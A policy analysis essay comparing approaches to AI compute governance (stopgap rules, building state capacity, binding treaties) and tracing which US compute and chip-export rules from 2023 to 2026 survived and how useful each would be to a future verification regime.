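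*Countermobilization* (Patashnik 2023) studies the stronger reaction in which a policy mobilises people against it. According to New Books Network's summary, policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. In the 1970s, for example, American consumers revolted against a federal rule that kept new cars from starting until the occupants had fastened their seat belts. A reporting threshold affects far fewer people, although a few rich companies can be formidable opponents. Foreign inspectors in data centres would be much more provocative on all three counts, so backlash may threaten the verification regime more than the stopgap.

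Patashnik has also studied how reforms can unravel without a public revolt. A law is more likely to last if companies and agencies make investments that depend on it, and if some former opponents come to benefit from it. A weak compute rule may require enough paperwork to annoy companies but too little investment to make anyone defend it. Many rules may have no noticeable effect in either direction. Jacobs and Mettler caution in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* that feedback effects don't always occur and that other influences may offset them.

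### Does political capital run out?

Political capital is the influence people can use to win support for a measure. Early fights deplete legislative time like a bank balance, since a committee that devotes a session to reporting thresholds cannot use it for inspections. But they don't always reduce credibility, which advocates lose by exaggerating and gain when a warning proves right. Coalitions may also grow stronger with use, because allies learn to work together and a successful policy attracts new ones.

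A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let K be the political capital that advocates have today and c the amount they spend on a stopgap. A share d of whatever they don't spend fades before the vote on verification, as friendly officials leave and attention moves elsewhere. The stopgap itself adds r by the time of that vote. The capital available then is:

with the stopgap: (1 − d)(K − c) + r

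without it: (1 − d)K

The stopgap leaves advocates better off if r, the capital it adds, is greater than (1 − d)c, the capital they would still have if they had not spent it on the stopgap. If nothing fades and the stopgap adds nothing, it is always a loss, as the bank-balance view implies. If it uses 30 units and 40 per cent of unspent capital fades, it needs to add more than 18 units to be worthwhile. In effect, Leicht argued in 2024 that r is small or even negative. Someone who thinks political opportunities close quickly will use a high value for d and more easily conclude that the stopgap is worthwhile.

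Events in 2026 don't fit well with the idea that rules simply draw down a fixed stock of political support. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) describes an industry campaign group, Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic had made a major donation to a rival group. Organised support had emerged alongside the organised opposition that Leicht predicted. Seven months later, OpenAI was calling for mandatory rules. Lehane attributes the need for new policy to a new stage in AI capabilities, so OpenAI's change is weak evidence that earlier rules had built support. It does suggest that any support they used up was not permanently lost.

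A better test would compare places where an early rule narrowly passed with places where a similar one narrowly failed. If fighting for a rule uses up political capital, sponsors in both groups should find the next bill harder to pass than sponsors who had not fought for one. If winning restores that capital, the next bill should be easier to pass in places that adopted the first rule than in places that rejected it. It should be harder to pass there if having the rule in force provokes opposition. Researchers could look at whether the same allies returned, how many concessions each additional vote required, and whether opponents complained about experience with the first rule.

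They would also need to measure administrative ability separately from political willingness, since one can rise while the other falls. In a forum discussion of *AI pause*, one participant claims that doing something once generally makes it easier to do again. Another replies that, given the politics of Covid measures, people may be no better prepared for a pandemic than they were in 2020. Governments learned how to run lockdowns, but that experience helps little if the public won't accept another one.

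## Two alternatives: build state capacity first, or go straight to a binding regime

Belfield and Leicht disagree about how a weak rule affects later politics. Other writers propose alternatives to a weak rule. Some want officials to learn about AI before restricting it, so that they can regulate competently if they need to. Others want a binding international limit now, because they think anything weaker would not remove the danger.

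### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up the means to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
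- Nobody knows what these systems will be able to do or which rules would suit them.
- Governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such large military uses.
- Competent oversight takes years to build, so governments can't wait until they plainly need it.

The last assumption matters most. Someone who accepted the other three but thought a government could assemble a good regulator in three months could still choose to do nothing.

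The strategy is radical because its proponents would commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. They think that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the remaining 5 per cent justifies the resources many times over. This is nearly the opposite of Leicht's advice to protect political capital. The case for the strategy also depends on the measures doing no harm. A programme with a 5 per cent chance of helping and a 10 per cent chance of provoking a serious backlash might not be worth having even if it required no resources.

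Their main recommendations are:

- Transparency and reporting: companies publish what they can without giving away trade secrets, and send more sensitive information to a federal office. Auditors would later check whether the companies' safety policies are adequate and whether the companies follow them.
- Whistleblower protection: employees can warn a federal agency about a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law.
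- Evaluation: Congress gives a legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.
- Technical hiring: agencies recruit more experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve corps from private companies whom they can call on in an emergency. Britain's equivalent of CAISI has roughly ten times its funding.

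Winter and Bullock also want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have taken a new law. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) goes further and calls for regulators that keep revising both their rules and their methods of learning.

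One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures only help officials find things out, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, concedes that he can't promise there will be no abuse. Another objection is that flexible rules give the public less say. Winter and Bullock accept that this is a problem, but expect an unprepared government to rush to act in a crisis, with even less public involvement. Some people would leave oversight to private bodies, but Winter and Bullock answer that a competent public office still has to license and supervise those bodies.

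They worry most about deliberate abuse, so they do not recommend wider emergency powers. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government punished the company for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

Politicians can also weaken capacity without abolishing it. A reader of Bullock's article pointed to a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that, by the reader's account, lets the president fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Few experts will plan a career in an agency whose direction may change completely every four years.

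### Safety institutes and emergency powers

Leicht reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by considering political opposition. He considered government AI safety institutes the main success of the previous two years. They met little resistance at first, because critics mostly objected to particular mandates and not to the institutes' existence. They ran into trouble when governments gave them contested rules to administer, as with the EU's AI Office, or created them alongside contested policies, as in the United States. He would have used the first period of political interest to fund the institutes and write them into law, so that their advice would carry weight when the next chance to legislate came.

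An institute of this kind only partly prepares a government for verification. It stays popular largely because it has no power to compel anyone, but inspectors need access that companies and states would prefer to refuse. Its staff also learn to test models, while the most promising checks between rival states involve accounting for chips. Officials would need to learn chip accounting elsewhere, perhaps at BIS.

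In 2024, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond defended using the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make leading developers disclose information about their models. He considered a compute threshold a reasonable temporary way to identify those developers, and the burden small for anyone spending over $100 million on a training run. But he thought it unwise to write a comprehensive AI statute while the basic categories were still changing.

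Hammond valued the disclosures partly because they preserve options, which is also why Winter and Bullock value them. The main difference is that Hammond wanted officials to have plenty of discretion when events move quickly. Emergency powers let a president impose a reporting duty without waiting for Congress, but they also let the next president cancel it just as quickly, as happened in January 2025.

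### Is a reporting duty capacity or a stopgap?

The reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 was a typical stopgap, but Winter and Bullock treat it as state capacity. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send BIS one email every few months. They write that none of the affected AI companies objected to the basic idea during the public consultation, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act.

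Leicht has put reporting in both categories. In 2024 he listed reporting obligations among the immediate costs that make early rules unpopular. In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), he placed safety reporting among the "low-hanging procedural fruit" that governments should pick first, along with transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Under his plan, governments would also build the capacity to use the information, then develop a market for independent audits, and finally write narrow rules for the problems the audits reveal. He may have changed his mind, or he may have had different duties in mind, since a report on safety practices need not involve a compute threshold.

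Supporters of hard limits also want a reporting requirement. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that whoever has custody of the chips report the computation done on them to a national agency and later to an international one, which could lower the permitted amount as algorithms improve. The first year's reports might look the same under any of these plans.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about terminology, and asking whether a rule forbids anything helps clarify it. Reporting duties and chip registers only create records, so someone who wants to build state capacity first can support both. An export licence requirement is a restriction because it blocks a sale until an official approves it. Know-your-customer checks fall in between because they create records but may also lead a cloud company to turn customers away.

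Winter and Bullock want the reports to inform a decision about whether to regulate, and would accept the answer that no regulation is needed. Belfield and the supporters of hard limits have already decided that governments should go further, and want the reports to help governments do so. They would also need to verify the reports, whereas a regulator can learn a lot from five cooperative companies without auditing their FLOP counts.

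### The argument for a treaty now

Drafts of a binding regime go back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could halt training above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. It has three parts: technical limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. The paper compares these to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to fall if one is missing. People will ignore a rule that nobody enforces. Enforcement without checks encourages secret cheating, and checks are useless without a clear rule to measure conduct against.

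This design includes several of the usual stopgaps, such as customer checks, registers and export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues think none of these measures can support a pause on its own, and they are probably right. But a chip register would help with export enforcement even without the other parts of the design.

MIRI's more detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition to prevent the development of AI that greatly exceeds human ability at all cognitive tasks. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, which is already public, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the proposed limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent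 of 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

The chip limit fits the ban better than it fits the monitoring rule. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to perform 10^22. A developer could therefore use unmonitored chips to enter the range that requires approval.

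Scher and colleagues reject less demanding plans for several reasons. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the pause might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Limiting compute alone would also fail in time. The proposal cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, something that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which is low enough to escape monitoring. The proposal would therefore ban some AI research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors could check such a ban, given that few people can currently advance the frontier and that they need compute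 to test their ideas. Having few experts to monitor will help inspectors less if AI systems take over the research.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to pause, on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive checks. Chips also become harder to track as they spread, and states may build secret facilities.

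### Missing technology and missing consent

Critics say that the regime needs technology nobody has built and that no government has agreed to it. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly the changes to chips. In response, MIRI proposes starting with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips and later replacing some of the inspectors with on-chip features. Scher and colleagues believe this would be technically sufficient if governments did it today.

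Their answer works better for declared sites than for hidden ones. The satellite method that Koopmanschap and Barten examined missed data centres below 10 megawatts, while the treaty's limit of 16 chips would cover a couple of servers that could fit in a cupboard. Scher and colleagues would also use sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. These might find enough hidden chips to prevent a very large training run, but they seem unlikely to be enough to enforce the 16-chip limit.

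Leicht focuses on consent. His March essay responded to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction. He argues that a pause works only with an enforceable treaty, which is the hardest part to get. He expects politicians who want a victory before the next election to pass the domestic pause and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers will then move abroad, and a single country that refuses to join could take them all. Even a failed campaign does damage, he adds, because moderate politicians can condemn it to show that they favour growth.

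One participant in the discussion of *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a response to Leicht, notes that the Sanders bill already bans chip exports to countries without comparable safeguards. That answers the prediction that a popular pause would omit export controls, but not Leicht's main point. Leicht mentions the ban himself and objects that it does nothing about chips already abroad or supply chains that move over time.

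Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist. They expect leaders to act once they understand the risk, and think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is reason enough. But to make leaders understand it, advocates would have to use the vivid warnings that Leicht thinks damage their credibility. A better argument for drafting the treaty now is that drafting takes little effort and the text would be useful if an accident suddenly changed leaders' minds.

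Proposals to go straight to a binding regime also allow for more interim steps than critics suggest. MIRI's plan includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept voluntary arrangements as a transition. Winter and Bullock, who oppose a treaty banning frontier development and see no realistic chance of one soon, urge its supporters to back the pair's own proposals in the meantime. Treaty supporters could agree to much of this without giving up their campaign, though Leicht objects to the campaign itself.

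Governments must also keep consenting to a binding regime. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. MIRI's draft treaty tries to deter withdrawal. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tries to build superintelligence, other members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the United States or China left, the other members would have to threaten a much stronger nuclear power.

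### The four positions compared

Few of these writers make explicit forecasts about a change of government, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from their proposals.

| Position | Advocates | In the next year | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopgaps build toward verification | Belfield | Start a chip register and tighten export controls | Chip controls survive because both parties support them |
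| Stopgaps crowd verification out | Leicht in 2024 | Hold back contested binding rules until the risks are more tangible | Rules linked to one party fall, while the coalition against them remains |
| Capacity comes first | Winter and Bullock; Leicht in 2026 | Pass reporting, transparency and whistleblower laws; hire experts; give testing bodies money and a legal basis | Expertise survives if the institutions rest on statute and stay out of partisan fights; new leaders decide how to use it |
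| Go straight to a binding regime | Scher and colleagues; Al Ramiah and colleagues | Campaign for a treaty, plan its verification and begin with transparency measures | Before a treaty, support can vanish; afterwards, the cost of leaving deters new leaders |

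## What outlived the US compute rules of 2023 to 2025

Between October 2023 and April 2025, the US government issued or proposed five compute rules. None operates today as first written, but parts survive in state law, export regulations and a renamed federal office. Most of the surviving federal parts concern foreign access to American chips. Almost none of the federal reporting duties on American developers remain, though a verification regime would need them just as much.

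### Executive Order 14110 and two unfinished proposals

President Biden based the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), set the threshold for models at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about current and planned training, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

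A very large cluster meant a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in 29 days. But a developer could reach the same total in 100 days with 30,000 chips, and a cluster of that size was exempt. Officials would then have had a report about the model but none about the data centre to compare it with.

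Companies sent some reports. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had started to require them, and BIS ran a pilot survey of developers that year. The government has not published the answers.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), as his letter to the Speaker of the House confirms. Some papers attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, but he signed that order three days later, and it already describes 14110 as revoked. Biden's AI order is the 59th of 78 actions on the rescission list, between one on vaccination requirements and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening statement of purpose discusses diversity programmes, the border and climate policy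 but not AI. Nothing in the text suggests that anyone weighed the compute threshold on its merits.

In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports quarterly. Each quarter, companies planning a large enough training run or cluster within the next six months would have notified the bureau, then answered its questions within 30 days. This proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act. Trump revoked the order behind it before BIS had finalised it, so it never took effect. A later president could revive it without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

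The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers came partly from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. That order told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, and it relied on the national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious hacking. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help hackers. The department's proposal combined the two requirements, and cloud companies would have had to certify their identity checks every year and report relevant training within 15 days.

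The department had not finalised this proposal either when Biden left office. But the revocation removed only what Biden had added to Trump's 2021 order. That order is number 13984, and the list of revoked orders starts at 13985. Trump also told the Speaker by letter that the hacking emergency remains in effect. A Commerce Secretary could apparently still finish the identity checks under the 2021 order, though the duty to report training runs would probably need a new legal basis.

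### The Diffusion Rule and the H20 licence

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most US controls on civilian technology. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) lists the rule's main parts. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries. Data-centre operators could have earned standing approval by meeting security conditions and limits on where they placed their chips. A separate control covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

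The AI Diffusion Rule took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) makes this sound final, but BIS had only stated an intention. It formally removed the rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and confirmed there that it had never enforced it. For 18 months, a worldwide licensing system had been legally in place but not enforced. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during that time which parts of the rule were still valid, since some had only restated earlier guidance.

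The H20 restriction had the opposite history, because officials used it to stop sales and then relented without repealing it. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government told the company by letter that it would now need a licence to sell the chip there. BIS can use such letters to impose a requirement on one company without publishing a rule. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August the two sides agreed that the government would receive 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

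The Bureau of Industry and Security later changed its general policy in the same direction. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau. An export control can evidently lose most of its effect without a change to its text.

### The 10^26 threshold in state law

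California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Those exact words also appear in Executive Order 14110 and in the final text of SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. The identical wording is good evidence that SB 53's drafters copied from the order, directly or through another document. A compute threshold alone would be weaker evidence, because that idea could have come from elsewhere.

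SB 53 also improves on the earlier rules by counting computing power from both the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This closes part of the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos worried about. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

The threshold's function changed, however. Under Biden's order, a company that planned to pass 10^26 had to tell the federal government about the training run. Under SB 53, developers above the threshold must publish information about their new models and report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. SB 53 does not require developers to declare how much compute each run used or where the cluster is. The threshold still determines which developers have duties, but those duties produce few figures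 that an inspector could check.

State law gives officials a reason to ask whether a model is above the threshold, and a dispute over that question could force a developer to show its calculations. This would be a slow and accidental way to build expertise in compute accounting. The state laws are also under threat, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

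### What the federal government kept

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute soon after Biden signed his order. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, and on the abilities of foreign models. The department also made it the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. The institute had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and CAISI continued to work with both.

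Testing models before release helps verification mostly indirectly. The staff who run the tests know what a dangerous capability looks like, and some companies have become used to giving them early access. But that access is voluntary, and the tests reveal little about how many chips a developer used or whether it trained another model it did not mention.

BIS kept several tools that reach further into the chip supply chain. One is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which applies US export law to foreign-made chips if companies make them with US technology. The Diffusion Rule had extended it worldwide, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept this extension when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule. BIS also kept a licence exception that helps manufacturers obtain advanced chips for production. The foreign direct product rule matters more to a verifier because it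 gives US officials a legal claim over chips that never pass through the United States.

The foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), also survived. BIS published it one day after the Diffusion Rule. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The rule presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise, and BIS already receives quarterly reports on chip designers under it. In November 2026 BIS made the rule stricter by removing some of the ways a foundry could overcome the presumption. A verification regime that tracks chips from the factory onwards would need records of this kind, as well as records of how many finished chips left the factory and who received them.

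The May 2025 guidance is a more unusual case because BIS published it while abandoning the Diffusion Rule. In one document, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export law. Another listed ways for exporters to spot buyers who might divert chips, and a policy statement dealt with cloud companies that train models for customers in China. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) concluded that companies would have to do more checking than before, even though the government was officially removing a burden. The guidance kept exporters attentive to remote access when BIS enforced no rule that explicitly mentioned it. In November 2026, BIS made much of the recommended checking a condition of lawful export.

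### What disappeared

The largest loss is the federal duty to report training runs and clusters. California and New York have kept the 10^26-operation threshold for models, but neither has replaced the cluster reports, which would have shown officials where the largest concentrations of chips were. Those locations matter more for compute accounting than the threshold does, because inspectors start with a list of data centres.

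The Commerce Department probably still has the answers to the 2024 survey. Outsiders have seen none of them, partly because the Defense Production Act restricts the disclosure of confidential business information. Even if officials have kept everything, one round of answers from a handful of companies is a poor baseline two years later. The questions may now be more useful than the answers, because whoever wrote them had to decide how to ask a company about a training run and had a chance to learn which questions companies misunderstood.

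The November 2026 rule removed the data-centre version of validated end-user status, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), although the general programme continues. The data-centre status had required inventory logs and twice-yearly reports, which Avellar and Grunewald could still count on in July 2026.

BIS created the data-centre status in 2024, before the Diffusion Rule, which only divided it into two types. When the bureau removed the later rule, it also removed the older scheme. Data centres that held the status may have kept their old logs, but the scheme no longer requires them to add new entries. Verifiers lost one of the few records of which chips were in a building, even though BIS was making its controls stricter that month.

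### The chip limits of November 2026

The new rule responds to a practice that US officials had noticed three years earlier. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore. *Throwing Away The Toaster* (Mondaq, 2025) quotes BIS in October 2023 as "concerned" about this and still considering a response. The Diffusion Rule addressed the practice indirectly by presuming that some cloud services for Chinese AI developers would lead to an illegal export of model weights. The gap reopened when BIS stopped enforcing the rule. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

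BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has commented. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act, as it had for the Diffusion Rule.

The most original part applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Subsidiaries of these companies count too. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its operator may have to apply for the licence. Data centres that already served them must obtain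 a licence within 90 days if they want to continue. By mid-February 2027, BIS should therefore have a list of sites that it could not easily have compiled itself.

BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The cluster threshold in Biden's order was about 130 times higher. The BIS limit could therefore cover customers long before they can train a frontier model, but officials will have to monitor far more data centres.

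BIS adds together data centres that share resources as one system, so splitting the work between them does not help. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. But it would have to use no more than half the computing power at each data centre, because BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covers any where such a company uses more.

Suppliers must now collect evidence of the identity checks that a data centre runs on its clients, including checks on who owns each one. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. This is a useful habit for companies to learn, because a verifier would also have to treat missing records as a problem. But the supplier has a commercial interest in believing the data centre's answers, and nobody independent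 has to confirm them.

An exemption for recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, would be even harder to check. A supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS to rely on the exemption. To confirm the report, an inspector would have to establish what the chips are computing, which nobody can learn from looking at the hardware.

The other main part requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only approved parties. In the first five countries, buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports naming the parties, destination, product and quantity. The reports do not appear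 to require individual chips' serial numbers. Officials can therefore see that 500 chips went to a firm in Malaysia, but they will need other evidence to show that the same 500 are still there.

### Is it the Diffusion Rule again?

Both rules rely on the same statute and restrict large foreign data centres. The Diffusion Rule allowed any customer up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this is more than twice the new limit, and expects more companies to exceed the new one.

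Otherwise the two rules work differently. Biden's officials wanted to manage how much computing power each part of the world could build up, so their rule would have applied even to friendly countries. Their successors have returned to a list of destinations that worry them, and added a test of who uses the chips. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) draws the same contrast between worldwide licensing and a narrower focus on remote access and five high-risk countries. The operator of a data centre in Poland with no Chinese customers would have had to worry about the first rule but has little reason to worry about the second.

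The November rule is best understood as a new approach to an old problem, which the government had made worse by dropping the Diffusion Rule before it had a replacement. BIS calls the data-centre control "a logical extension of existing controls", meaning the older restrictions on selling chips to Chinese companies, and does not present the November rule as a successor to the Diffusion Rule. This is some evidence for Belfield's expectation that governments will tighten a control when they find a gap in it. The Diffusion Rule may have helped by setting out one way to restrict cloud services, but the new rule uses a different mechanism, and officials had other reasons to act.

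*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department under pressure over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and notes that the rule appeared just as Trump set off to meet President Xi Jinping. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's official term for AI, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. If early rules are mainly useful for training a specialist agency, it is discouraging that other parts of government took over when the agency's subject became urgent.

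The rule also stands on uncertain legal ground. BIS said in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, and Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that the bureau repeated this in 2014. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale doubts whether the existing statute supports every part of the new rule, so a court could end the rule sooner than a change of president would.

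It does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia might try to rent them in Virginia. The cloud proposal of January 2024 dealt with this kind of customer. Finishing that proposal would be a simple way to close the gap. It would also give officials records from American providers, which a verification regime would have to cover anyway.

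### What a verifier could use today

The table includes the November 2026 controls because they have replaced some of the earlier tools.

| Element | Legal form | Present state | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reports on training runs and large clusters | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | Revoked in January 2025; survey answers unpublished | Past questions could serve as a draft declaration form |
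| Quarterly reports to BIS | Proposed regulation | Never applied | A ready-made timetable and procedure |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed regulation under emergency powers | Never applied; the 2021 order remains | Could show who rents chips in the United States |
| 10^26 threshold | State statutes | In force in California; New York follows in January 2027 | Identifies developers, but produces few compute figures |
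| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Office within the Commerce Department | Operating, mainly through voluntary agreements | Experience with testing models, little with counting chips |
| Worldwide foreign direct product rule | Export regulation | Retained | A legal claim over chips made and sold abroad |
| Checks by chip foundries | Export regulation | In force; stricter since November 2026 | Records from the start of the supply chain |
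| Inventory logs of approved foreign data centres | Condition of an export authorisation | Scheme removed in November 2026 | Old logs at best |
| BIS guidance of May 2025 | Non-binding guidance | Partly turned into binding duties | Warning signs that inspectors can reuse |
| Customer checks and monthly shipment reports | Interim final rule | In force since November 2026 | Information on users and shipments, without independent checks |

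Several of these elements would save time if the United States ever joined a verification regime. Even together, though, they would leave out much of the information needed about domestic AI development, because the federal government has better records of chip exports than of training runs in the United States. A rival government that opened its own data centres to inspectors would want the same information about American developers, and the federal government no longer requires them to provide it.

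### Why some parts survived

Pahle and colleagues advise writing rules into statute, which suggests that a rule's survival depends on its legal form. The 10^26 threshold fits this well. It disappeared from the executive order and the export regulations but stayed in California and New York statutes, which a president cannot repeal.

Legal form does not explain what happened to several federal measures. The administration kept CAISI even though it had no statute of its own. The foundry rule is an even clearer counterexample. BIS published it within a day of the Diffusion Rule and in the same form, but the new administration tightened the foundry rule and abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The May 2025 guidance had the weakest legal form of all, yet much of its content later became binding.

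Perhaps measures survive if people outside the administration use them. This explains CAISI's survival fairly well. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and organisations, including leading AI developers, asked Congress to make the institute permanent by law. Manufacturers likewise benefited from the licence exception that BIS retained. The Diffusion Rule had many outside opponents, including chip companies and allied governments, and few people depended on it. But the foundry rule is hard to explain this way too, because it gives foundries extra paperwork, may lose them business, and has no obvious supporters comparable to the institute's.

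Most of the surviving federal measures also served the new administration's own aims. The foundry rule and the worldwide controls on foreign-made chips help keep advanced computing power from China. CAISI received a security mandate and began testing Chinese models. Reports from American developers had no comparable use for a president who had promised to free those developers from regulation. The inventory logs are an exception. They could have helped catch smugglers, but BIS removed the scheme anyway, perhaps because it had become too closely tied to the Diffusion Rule.

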